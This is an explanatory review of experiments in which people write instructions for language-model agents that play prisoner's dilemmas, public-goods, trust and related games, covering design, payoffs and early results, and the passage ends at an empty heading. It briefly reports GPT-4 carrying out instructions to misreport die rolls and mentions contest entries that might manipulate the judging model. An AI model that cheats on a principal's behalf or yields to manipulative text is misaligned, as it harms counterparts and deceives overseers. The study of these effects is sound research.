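# Experiments on people instructing language-model assistants to play social dilemmas for them

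## What do participants do in these experiments, and what is measured?

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate. For example, each boat in a fishing fleet earns more by catching more, but if every boat does so, the stock collapses. Economists and psychologists study such situations by having people play small games for real money. In a newer line of experiments, participants tell a language model in writing how to play for them. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to written requests. The model makes the moves, and the participant keeps the earnings.

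In 1980, long before people could instruct a program in plain English, Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a repeated dilemma against one another. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* takes this tournament as its model. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move. Axelrod's entrants had to specify in code what their programs would do in every situation. Someone who tells a language model to "be fair, but don't let them walk over you" leaves most of those choices to the model. The model's play may differ from how she would have played, either because she asked for something she would not have done herself or because the model did something she did not ask for. Most of the difficulty in these experiments lies in telling which of these happened.

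Economists call the person who gives an instruction the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Here the principal is the participant who instructs the agent and receives its earnings. The agent is the system that makes the moves, normally a language model. The counterpart is the person on the other side of the game, or that person's agent. In older research on principals and agents, problems usually arise because the agent has interests of his own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) instead examines problems that arise because the principal may be unable to say fully what she wants. Its example is a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover. In a social dilemma, the counterpart also gains or loses from what the principal leaves out.

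Experiments that combine written instructions with a classic social dilemma are still rare. The closest fit is a programme by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, which RC Trust (2026), their research centre in Germany, has outlined. It covers four games and a planned 3,200 participants, who decide for themselves, must delegate to an agent, or choose whether to delegate. Those who delegate write a prompt, define rules, set a goal or select training data, depending on the type of agent. Much of the remaining evidence comes from related studies of agents that people program, tasks that reward cheating, bargaining, and models that are not acting on anyone's behalf.

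### From the rules to the payment

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) describe every step of a delegation experiment in the third of four studies in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They recruited 390 people in the United States as principals. Each participant sees ten die rolls on a screen and reports them, earning one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2, and so on up to six. Participants can earn more by lying, but no counterpart loses by it, so the task is not a social dilemma. The experiment still follows the order of events that a dilemma experiment needs.

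Participants read a description of the task and a table showing how much money each possible report earns. They get two attempts at each question of a comprehension check, and they can't earn a bonus if they fail it. They then complete three tasks in random order. In one, they report die rolls themselves. In the other two, they write a short instruction of at least eight characters, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Before writing, they watch a short video of the chatbot carrying out an honest, a partly dishonest and a fully dishonest instruction, because many people have no clear idea how a chatbot will interpret their words. Participants know that the experimenters will pick one of the three tasks at random and pay them for that one, so they have a reason to take each task seriously.

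The agents act after the principals have written their instructions. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a prompt that described the task and the payoffs, identified it as the delegate, and included the principal's instructions. GPT-4 then returned ten reports. They repeated this five times for each instruction because a model can answer the same text differently. Another 975 people did the same task as human agents and could earn five cents for each report that matched what the principal had expected.

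In a prisoner's dilemma, both people's earnings depend on two moves, rather than one as in the die task. The principal writes her instruction without knowing what the counterpart will do. Her agent picks one move, and the counterpart or the counterpart's agent picks the other. The sums are small in nearly all of this research. The bonus in the die task was at most 60 cents. Ellis and Huang, whose agents chose between lotteries, paid about $12 for a 27-minute session, including a flat fee of $5.

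To find out whether delegating changes anything, researchers compare it with direct play, a condition in which participants make the moves themselves. In this study, Köbis and colleagues had every principal do both. This allows a comparison within one person, but one task may influence the other, since somebody who has just reported honestly may feel bound to instruct honestly. In their first two studies, they assigned each person to a single condition. Delegation was voluntary in one of those conditions, and about half of the people who could use a machine did so. Differences between these people and the direct players may therefore come from the sort of person who chooses to delegate rather than from delegating itself.

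Smaller design choices also matter, such as whether participants see sample prompts. Ellis and Huang showed none, because people tend to anchor on whatever they see. Köbis and colleagues did show samples. A sample helps people who have never instructed a model, but it may also suggest to them what people normally ask for. Ellis and Huang also kept everyone on the writing screen for at least a minute so that nobody gained by rushing.

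Prose is one of several interfaces, or ways of instructing an agent. Elsewhere in the same paper, Köbis and colleagues had principals write explicit rules (for each number on the die, the number to report), choose one of three example datasets from which a simple program would learn, or turn a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a supplementary study, principals picked a ready-made agent after looking at its past reports. Researchers can read the request directly from a rule or a dial setting, but they have to interpret prose, and the same sentence can mean different things in different games.

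### The games and their payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A common version uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the principal's points first and the counterpart's second.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, and defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which compares models with people in this game, notes that defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Yet if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Experimenters often have the same pair play many rounds, which gives both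 players a reason to cooperate because each can respond to a defection in the next round. If everybody knows which round is the last, though, standard theory still recommends defecting throughout. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

The public-goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment of e tokens and puts some number c of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, larger than 1 and smaller than N, and divides it equally among all players, contributors or not. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write player i's payoff as

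π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c_1 + … + c_N) / N.

With four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, which is the rate in the instructions that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reproduces. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free-rider keeps 20 and receives 0.4 × 60 = 24, for a total of 44, while the contributors get 24 each. If only one player gives everything and the others give nothing, that player ends with 8. For each token given, the giver loses 0.6 overall and the group as a whole gains 0.6.

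Contributions vary in size, so researchers need cut-offs to decide what counts as cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an agent a high contributor if it gives at least 15 of its 20 tokens and a free-rider if it gives 5 or fewer. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents built on Claude had a cooperation rate of 100% with an average contribution of 10 tokens out of 20. An agent that gives 10 tokens is neither a high contributor nor a free-rider by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' stricter cut-offs, so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable.

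The trust game is a social dilemma in which the players move one after the other. A sender with $10 may pass on any part of it, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver returns as much as he likes. If the sender passes on everything and the receiver returns half of the $30, each has $15. If the sender passes on nothing, she keeps $10 and the receiver gets nothing. A purely selfish receiver returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing, so both miss a possible gain. Livingston, Rankich and Shen (2024), in *Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?*, made ChatGPT the receiver and, in turn, asked it to return what a rational person would, asked it to return what a believer in fairness and reciprocity would, and gave it no guidance. The experimenters wrote these prompts and the participants played the sender, so the design can show how an agent responds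 to different requests but not what principals request.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, used a $10 version with ChatGPT as an optional helper. The pair's total is the same however the money is divided, so the game measures generosity and is not strictly a social dilemma, although Terrucha and Köbis count it among their four.

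In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind snow and each would rather the other shovelled. If a clear road is worth 4 to each driver and digging subtracts 2 in total, they get 3 each when they share the work. If only one digs, the digger gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither digs, both get 0. Each is tempted to leave the work to the other, but digging alone is still better than staying stuck, so defection is not always the better move and the game is a dilemma only in a looser sense.

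In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. They catch the stag, worth 4 to each, only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare, worth 3, alone. A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best by hunting it too, so the game is not strictly a dilemma. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for language models, lists it as coordination under risk.

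"Get me as much money as you can" therefore means something different in each game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it means the agent should defect. In the stag hunt, it could mean either move, depending on what the agent expects the counterpart to do. In snowdrift, it means the agent should do the opposite of what the counterpart does. A researcher who codes every selfish-sounding instruction as a request to defect will therefore misclassify instructions in the stag hunt and snowdrift, though not in the prisoner's dilemma.

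### Sorting the instructions

These experiments measure three quantities. The first is the rate of cooperation in direct play. The second is the mix of requests: how many principals ask the agent to cooperate, how many ask it to seek an advantage, how many ask it to make its move depend on the counterpart, and how many ask for nothing definite. The third is compliance, the share of requests the agent carries out. Researchers must calculate it separately for each kind of request, because an agent may follow nearly every request to cooperate but refuse requests to exploit. When a principal asks for nothing definite, compliance cannot be measured, and the agent's move shows the model's default behaviour.

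Köbis and colleagues classified the instructions in three ways. After the tasks, each principal saw her text again and stated, for ten given rolls, what she had meant the agent to report. In addition, 98 raters, who did not know whether a text was meant for a person or a machine, labelled the texts as honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest. GPT-4 applied the same labels and, as a check on its consistency, predicted the total that each instruction would produce.

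Participants know what they meant by their instructions, but they report it afterwards, and Köbis and colleagues warn that they may make their intentions sound more honest than they were. In a social dilemma, they might make them sound fairer. Raters have no such motive, but they have only the words to go on, and in this study they saw more requests for partial cheating than the participants or GPT-4 did. A model can classify large numbers of texts quickly; *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) used one to classify what participants in 307 games wrote to an AI adviser. But in the die task, GPT-4 both labelled the instructions and carried them out, so it could misread a phrase the same way both times, and the error would look like compliance. Köbis and colleagues' main finding on compliance held under all three sets of labels, so this concern applies more to studies that rely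 on a model alone.

How instructions are labelled also determines what counts as compliance. Suppose a principal in a prisoner's dilemma wants her agent to defect but writes only "be smart about this", and the agent cooperates. The agent failed to comply if the instruction is labelled by her intention. If it is labelled by her words, she made no definite request, so the agent's move shows only its default. Labelling by intention is right for studying whether people get what they want, while labelling by wording is right for studying whether a model follows instructions.

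Ellis and Huang compare the agent's choices with the participant's own instead of using labels. After writing their prompts, participants made their own choices in 13 new pairs of lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agent's choices in the same pairs. The share of matches shows how well the agent stood in for the participant. This measure seems reasonable to me for lotteries, because a person who likes safe bets presumably wants an agent that takes them.

 

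In a social dilemma, we cannot presume that people want their agent to choose as they would. Someone may cooperate when she makes the move herself but want her agent to take advantage of the other player. The experiments are partly meant to find out whether people do this. A low match rate between a person's choices and her agent's could mean that the prompt was clumsy, that the agent did not follow it, or that she wanted the agent to choose differently.

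Conditional instructions such as "copy the other player" are the hardest to classify because they specify neither cooperation nor defection. In a single simultaneous round, the agent has no move to copy and has to guess. In a repeated game, the instruction doesn't specify the opening move. Two agents that copy each other after the first round will always cooperate if both open with cooperation and never cooperate if both open with defection. If they open differently, they swap moves every round and the cooperation rate is 50%. The counterpart matters as much as the opening move. Over ten rounds, an agent that opens with cooperation and then copies will cooperate ten times against a steady cooperator and once against a steady defector. In a group, it is also unclear whom to copy. The programmed "conditional cooperator" in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) matched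 the average contribution of the previous round, but a principal who writes "do what the others do" might mean the majority or the most generous player.

Researchers can try to infer a player's strategy from their moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does this for strategies such as always cooperating, always defecting and tit for tat. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) estimates the strategies people use in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, including grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. The method needs a counterpart who sometimes defects, because tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce identical moves against one who never does.

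Researchers can also turn the text into code. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), a model converted written strategies into short programs that return "cooperate" or "defect" for any history of play. A researcher can run such a program against every kind of counterpart. However, those strategies were written by models in the language of game theory. A participant might write "play nice unless they're a jerk", and translating that into code would require deciding how many defections make someone a jerk.

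A conditional instruction can also refer to the counterpart's instruction instead of their moves. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, people submit a few paragraphs of strategy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, can see the recipient's text when it divides the money. "Give half to anyone whose strategy gives half" can therefore work even in a single round, although it becomes circular if both people submit it. A reader of the proposal objected that the best entry might be a text that manipulates the model; the organisers review entries by hand and reject clear attempts. For ordinary dilemmas, it is safest to put conditional requests in their own group and to report the agent's moves separately for each of the counterpart's possible moves.

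Some studies exclude participants because of the instructions they wrote. Ellis and Huang dropped six of 296 participants because their prompts were completely uninformative (two were empty, and one read "select A"), and another 23 because they had pasted text in. In a tax version of their experiment, Köbis and colleagues removed 257 of 993 participants for nonsensical instructions, mostly from people who had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to apply the tax or change its rate. Both decisions are reasonable given what those studies were testing. In a social dilemma, though, empty or muddled instructions should stay in the data, because outside the laboratory the agent would still have to choose a move, and that choice would affect the other player.

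### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, 50% of participants cooperate when they play directly. Of the instructions that other participants write for an agent, 40% ask for cooperation, 35% ask for defection and 25% are vague. Models A and B follow clear instructions equally well and differ only in how they act on vague ones. Each kind of instruction contributes its share multiplied by the agent's cooperation rate for that kind, and the three contributions add up to the overall cooperation rate.

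| Request | Share of instructions | Model A cooperates | Adds to total | Model B cooperates | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 40% | 95% | 38.00 | 95% | 38.00 |
| Defect | 35% | 5% | 1.75 | 5% | 1.75 |
| Vague | 25% | 60% | 15.00 | 10% | 2.50 |
| **Total cooperation** | | | **54.75%** | | **42.25%** |

With model A, delegation appears to make people more cooperative than direct play, although only 40% of them asked for cooperation. With model B, it appears to make them less cooperative than direct play. The people and their instructions are the same in both cases, and both models carried out 95% of the clear requests.

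Many other combinations of requests and agent behavior would produce the same total, or nearly the same. An agent that ignored its instructions and cooperated at random in 54.75% of cases would match model A's total exactly. If no principals wrote vaguely, 55% asked for cooperation and 45% for defection, and compliance stayed at 95%, the total would be 54.5%. We therefore can't tell from the outcome alone what people wanted or whether the agent was faithful. Even the requests don't fully show what people wanted. If none of the vague writers had cooperation in mind, 40% of principals wanted it, and if all of them did, 65% wanted it. The 50% cooperation rate in direct play lies between the two.

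A spread from 60% to 10% in default behaviour is modest compared with that of real models. Their cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, though Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. Totals can also hide differences when there is no principal. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared models with people in repeated dilemmas on networks, and found that the models resembled people in the group's overall cooperation but not in how individual players behaved.

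The model's default also affects how much each player earns. Suppose the counterpart in the invented example cooperates half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates earns its principal 1.5 points on average, and one that defects earns 3. A principal who writes a vague instruction therefore earns an average of 2.1 points with model A and 2.85 with model B, while her counterpart earns 2.6 against model A and 0.85 against model B. Using model B instead of model A gains her 0.75 points and loses her counterpart 1.75, although neither of them chose the difference between the models' defaults.

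## Do people ask an agent for less cooperation than they choose themselves?

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis appear to be the only researchers who have compared direct play with play through an agent across several classic games. In their first results, participants were more generous through an agent than when they played directly in the dictator game, but less cooperative through an agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Terrucha presented the study, "Delegation to artificial intelligence in social dilemmas", at a conference in Shimonoseki, Japan, in June 2026, and RC Trust published a summary the following month.

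### The first results

Participants can in principle get the agent to make exactly the move they would have made themselves, whether they define rules, set a goal, pick training data or write a prompt. RC Trust therefore calls it remarkable that delegating seemed to change people's choices at all, and suggests that delegating may shift their preferences.

Nobody outside the project can tell how large the differences are, because RC Trust gives only their direction. It also pools the four kinds of agent, so there is no separate result for people who wrote prompts. Terrucha and Köbis preregistered the programme, recording their plans before they collected the data, but they do not seem to have released a paper or a dataset yet. Terrucha writes in her profile on the centre's website, *Dr. Inês Terrucha*, that she is still running experiments of this kind. The four papers she lists there all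 concern an older set-up, the collective-risk dilemma, in which the members of a group must together contribute enough to avert a loss.

The missing breakdown matters because a fall in cooperation can come from the request or, when the prompt is vague, from the model's default behaviour. Recent models tend to defect. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes six models that played one another without anyone's instructions and scored 0.072 on average, where 0 means that everybody defects and 1 means full cooperation. Only GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sometimes cooperated. If Terrucha and Köbis used a recent model, some of their agents may have defected even though nobody asked them to.

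Pooling the results for different kinds of agent could hide differences between them. Suppose half of the participants cooperate in direct play, half cooperate through each of the three simpler kinds of agent, and only 10% cooperate through a language model. The average over the four kinds is then 40%, so delegation seems to lower cooperation by ten percentage points even though three of the four interfaces had no effect. Such differences are likely, since Köbis and colleagues found that the share of people requesting dishonesty in the die task varied with the interface.

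Spread evenly over four games and four kinds of agent, the planned sample of 3,200 leaves 200 people for each pairing of game and agent. A difference in cooperation of less than about ten percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be chance. If each person also goes through only one of the three conditions (direct play, required delegation or optional delegation), the groups shrink to about 67 and that threshold rises to 17 points. RC Trust does not state how Terrucha and Köbis divide the sample, or how much of it the first results cover. The pooled comparison for each game is probably more reliable than any result for prompts alone will be.

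RC Trust puts most weight on a different finding. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more than playing directly, and less likely if direct play had earned them more. RC Trust interprets this as a strategy for making money. With full control over the agent, however, delegating should not by itself change earnings, because an agent that defects earns what its principal would have earned by defecting against the same counterpart. Delegation can earn more only if people request moves they would not have made themselves, the agent departs from the request, counterparts treat agents differently, or people get lucky. Someone who cooperates in direct play and meets a defector gets 0 points. If her agent then cooperates and happens to meet a cooperator, she gets 3 and may wrongly conclude that the agent plays better than she does.

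Following earnings in this way would also distort results in the condition where people may choose whether to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defecting agent earns twice as much as a cooperating one if counterparts cooperate half the time, as in the worked example, so principals who ask for defection have more reason to delegate again. Over several rounds they would make up a growing share of the delegators, and cooperation through agents would fall even if delegating had not changed anyone's request. Required delegation avoids this problem because nobody can leave. In the dictator game, a generous agent costs its principal money, so generous principals should return to direct play and leave the less generous ones with agents. That would lower giving through agents, so the reported rise in giving is hard to explain by who chose to delegate.

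If the same people go through all three conditions and always play directly first, their later moves may also differ simply because they have learned how others behave. Randomising the order would deal with this, as would a comparison group that plays directly twice.

### Selfishness or low expectations

Two things might explain why giving rises in one game while cooperation falls in three others. Delegating might make people more selfish, perhaps because they feel less responsible for a selfish move when an agent makes it. Tontrup and Sprigman designed their dictator experiment around this possibility, since earlier research had found that people hand self-interested decisions to human agents to feel less responsible for them. Alternatively, people may expect less cooperation from the other side when agents are involved, and cooperate less themselves to avoid being exploited.

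Let p be a principal's estimate of the chance that the counterpart cooperates. With the stag hunt payoffs from the previous section, hunting the stag earns 4p points on average and hunting the hare earns 3, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. A principal whose estimate drops from 80% to 70% should switch to the hare, and the lower estimate alone explains the fall in cooperation.

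In snowdrift the same reasoning gives the opposite result. If the other driver digs with probability p, digging earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, and not digging earns 4p, so digging is better whenever p is below 2/3. A driver who becomes less confident that the other will dig therefore has more reason to dig, because if neither does, both stay stuck. If people cared only about their own earnings and delegation made them expect less cooperation from others, cooperation in snowdrift should have risen, but Terrucha and Köbis found that it fell.

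In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who cares only about money will defect whatever she expects, because defecting earns her 1 + p points more than cooperating, a gain at any value of p. Someone with unconditional concern for her counterpart has more reason to cooperate as p falls, because the 1 + p points she gives up shrink while the extra 4 − p points her counterpart receives grow. Low expectations therefore reduce cooperation in this game only among people who are willing to cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector. The same attitude would explain snowdrift, where a driver may refuse to dig for someone she expects to sit in the car, even though refusing costs her money.

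Greater selfishness predicts less cooperation in all three games. Suppose a principal values her counterpart's points half as much as her own. She hunts the stag if p is above 1/2 and digs if p is below 8/9. If she stops caring about the counterpart, she hunts the stag only if p is above 3/4 and digs only if p is below 2/3, so she cooperates in fewer situations. In the prisoner's dilemma with p at 1/2, she cooperates if she values the counterpart's points at more than 43% of her own.

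| Game | People become more selfish | People expect less and care only about their own earnings | People expect less and cooperate only with likely cooperators | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Less giving | No change | No change | More giving |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Less cooperation | No change | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
| Stag hunt | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
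| Snowdrift | Less cooperation | More cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |

The dictator game separates the two explanations because the recipient makes no move, so the giver can't be exploited and expectations of others shouldn't matter. A general turn towards selfishness should therefore clearly reduce giving. Giving rose instead, which favours the explanation that people expect little cooperation and are reluctant to cooperate with those who won't do the same. But that explanation predicts no change in the dictator game, so it doesn't account for the increase. Some agents may have divided the money more evenly than their principals asked, or having to spell out a rule may have made people think harder about what would be fair. A breakdown by interface would help distinguish these possibilities too. If giving rose only among people who wrote prompts, the model would be the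 more likely cause. If it rose among people who wrote explicit rules, the principals themselves must have wanted to give more.

A narrower kind of selfishness would also fit the results. People might treat delegation as a contest and become more ruthless only towards someone who can make a move against them. They would then cooperate less in the three games with an active counterpart and have no reason to change in the dictator game. Low expectations predict the same pattern, so researchers would have to measure what participants expected to distinguish the two explanations.

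### What data on beliefs would decide it

Some evidence suggests that people expect agents to be uncooperative. Participants in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), an experiment Terrucha also worked on, wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less to the common effort. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) found people less cooperative when ChatGPT might be deciding for the other player, and PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) attributes this to an expectation that the AI would be self-serving. However, those participants were facing an agent, not instructing one. Low expectations of agents can explain how principals behave only if principals think the other side is also using an agent or will respond badly to theirs. RC Trust does not describe what participants knew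 about their counterparts.

Low expectations do not always reduce cooperation. In the 2022 experiment, people contributed more when they delegated, even though they were pessimistic about agents. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) also found that people who programmed their delegates contributed more. In a collective-risk dilemma, everyone risks a loss if the group contributes too little, so a participant who expects little from the others may make up the difference, as a driver might in the snowdrift game.

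The most direct test would ask participants, before each decision, how many of 100 counterparts they expect to cooperate, and pay them for accurate answers. Terrucha and Köbis would need these estimates both from people who play directly and from people who instruct an agent. If the two groups gave the same estimates, low expectations could not explain the fall in cooperation. If the delegators gave lower estimates, the study could then compare people with equal expectations. Suppose that, among participants who expect 60 of 100 counterparts to cooperate, 55% of direct players cooperate and 55% of delegators ask their agent to cooperate, and that the two groups' rates also match at every other level of expectation. The whole fall would then be associated with lower expectations. If only 40% of the delegators at the same level asked for cooperation, delegating would have changed what they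 wanted.

Stated expectations are not fully reliable, because someone who has decided to defect may justify it by claiming that others would have defected too. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the expectations themselves. They could tell one randomly assigned group that 70 of the last 100 counterparts cooperated and another that 30 did, using results from real sessions so that both statements are true. If delegation still lowered cooperation by the same amount in both groups, pessimism about the counterpart would be an unlikely cause.

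A better test would remove the principal's uncertainty about what the counterpart will do. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. A principal whose agent moves second can give one instruction for a counterpart who has cooperated and another for one who has defected. If people return cooperation less often through an agent than they do in person, they have become more selfish or more competitive. If they return it equally often, and the difference appears only when both sides move at once, their expectations about the counterpart are the better explanation. With a language-model agent, the experimenters would have to read the instructions as well as count the moves, since the model might fail to return cooperation even when its principal asked for it.

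### Contests with submitted prompts

Apart from this programme, the clearest cases of people writing prompts for a prisoner's dilemma are contests. These resemble Axelrod's tournament more than a laboratory experiment, because people enter out of interest, can study the rules for as long as they like, and nobody measures how they would have played themselves. Researchers can learn at most what people request and whether the agent complies.

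Softmax's *Ledger* is an ongoing contest in which each entrant submits only a prompt, and Claude plays using it. Eight agents play under permanent aliases, and each meets every other agent twice over 14 rounds. Half of the pairings are prisoner's dilemmas, 30% are trust games and 20% are ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects it. In all three games, fair play pays 6 coins, exploiting a partner pays 10 to 12, and the exploited partner gets nothing. Before each move, Claude sees the partner's full public record and a board of one-line reviews by earlier partners. In the trust game, the receiver commits to returning a certain percentage before it learns what the sender did, so a researcher could measure how trustworthy each prompt makes the agent separately from how the sender behaved.

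Requests in this contest should be more cooperative than requests from people who keep what their agents earn, because the scoring rule protects trusting prompts and makes occasional cheating pointless. Softmax ranks agents by the median of their 14 payoffs, which is halfway between the seventh and eighth highest. An agent that plays fairly and is exploited six times collects only 48 coins, but its median is still 6. One that exploits four partners for 10 coins each and plays fairly with the other ten collects 100 coins, and its median is also 6. Exploitation would raise its median only if it succeeded in at least half of its meetings, which is hard when everyone can see its record. The incentive to cooperate is a side effect, as Softmax chose the median to stop groups of entrants from inflating one another's scores.

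Only seven prompts were competing by round 359. All seven tied for the win in that round's single episode, and each had a rating of about 1,000. Such a tie could occur if every agent played fairly or if every agent defected. Softmax has not published an analysis of the prompts' instructions. Even so, *Ledger* seems to be the only case of people writing prompts for an agent in a trust game, though each prompt must also cover two other games.

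Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that he ran a small "open-prompt" prisoner's dilemma tournament with a cash prize for the top entry. The name suggests that agents could read each other's prompts. He gives no results, but he explains why entries to such a tournament may misrepresent what people want. An entrant who is paid by rank gains when others do badly. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and only two entrants, cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 points and a tie, while defecting against one wins 5 to 0. Prizes for the top few also favour gambles, because a 10% chance of finishing first can be worth more than a reliably good score in the middle of the table.

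Oesterheld guesses that spite plays a fairly small part in simple prisoner's dilemmas, where players have no way to hurt one another at little loss to themselves, and that it matters less as the number of entrants grows. To address it, he proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, having each agent play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own, so that nobody competes with the people whose earnings they affect. Each strategy then meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score less precise. A researcher using a contest to study requests would do well to adopt this design or to pay entrants in proportion to their points.

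The contest in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 divides money after reading both players' strategies is a dictator game whose scoring makes it a social dilemma. Every entrant is the dictator in some rounds and the recipient in others, and the score rises with the logarithm of the amount received, so going from 30 units to 60 adds less than going from almost nothing to 30. Two entrants who always split evenly therefore both score higher than two who always keep everything, yet each would gain by keeping everything while the other splits.

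Three rounds from an example tournament show how literally the model can apply such texts. In *Round 9*, the dictator's strategy is to keep all 60 units whatever happens, and the model does so. In *Round 6*, the strategy is to split evenly only when this is both necessary and sufficient to make the other player split in return. The recipient is friendly to everybody, so splitting is not necessary, and the model keeps all 60. In *Round 18*, the strategy is to cooperate with conditional cooperators and avoid subsidising anyone who does not reciprocate, and the model gives the friendly recipient nothing. A researcher who looked only at the money would count three selfish requests, although two of the strategies include cooperating with certain kinds of partner.

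These rounds are better evidence of how well the model follows instructions than of what people ask it to do. The organiser may have written the example strategies himself, and the model was told to follow only the dictator's strategy, which leaves little room for its default behaviour. Without that instruction, an ordinary assistant might well have given the friendly player something.

The largest contest in this area is less directly comparable. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, that attracted 197 participants and 878 submission attempts. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, all of which ran on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model. Instead of just writing an instruction, the teams built whole agents with long-term and working memory,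 which acted in social scenarios where private and common interests partly conflict. The organisers scored the agents on individual returns and arranged the scenarios so that defecting usually lowered an agent's own result. Even an entrant who wanted only to win had good reason to build a cooperative agent, so we cannot tell from the designs how many entrants cared about the other side. Participants also averaged more than four attempts each, so they could revise their agents repeatedly, whereas a principal in most experiments writes one instruction and cannot change it.

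### Public goods and the trials under way

There seems to be no study in which participants write the prompt for an agent that plays a public-goods game. For the trust game there is only *Ledger*, and for the prisoner's dilemma there are the contests and the pooled results from Terrucha and Köbis. Reviews of the field show the same gap. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation and that its effect depends partly on the structure of the game. The delegation experiments they cite for this are the 2022 study of the collective-risk dilemma and the work of Köbis and colleagues on dishonesty. Participants did not write prompts for a classic dilemma in either.

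Several studies come close to answering this question, but in none of them do participants instruct an agent that then plays for them. Kosch, Fernandes and colleagues gave only some players AI assistance in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and overall cooperation did not change significantly. Participants still made the moves, so the result concerns how help affects a person's own choice. In the trust game that Livingston and colleagues designed, ChatGPT makes a move, but the researchers wrote its instructions. *AI as an Agent*, a registered trial by Hua and Innes (2026), varies how far the AI represents one person's interests against another's, whether it makes the final decision or only gives advice, and whether the people affected can observe its choices. This design can show how an agent treats two people whose interests conflict, but the experimenters set the objectives, so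 it can't show which ones people would have chosen.

*AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games* (Jiang and Ye, 2026) describes the trial that comes closest to filling the gap for public goods. Jiang and Ye plan to recruit 500 to 600 people for a dictator game, a trust game and a public-goods game, and to collect data until 31 December 2026. Everyone first plays without AI. In a second wave, 300 to 400 of them may consult an AI assistant before deciding, and the remaining 150 to 200 play without it again. Jiang and Ye will compare how much choices change in each group, to separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of repeating the games.

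Participants in this trial record each prompt they give the assistant and the reply they receive, and the researchers will sort the prompts into categories. The assistant does not play, so a prompt may be a question such as "what do most people give?" rather than a request. But the categories could still show whether people who turn to an AI in a public-goods game mostly ask how to earn more or how to be fair. Jiang and Ye also plan to measure what participants expect others to contribute and how those expectations change between the waves. If expectations fall among people with access to the assistant but hold steady in the comparison group, then contact with an AI can make people more pessimistic about others even when they make the decision themselves.

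## Do people ask for more cooperation when they program or pick an agent?

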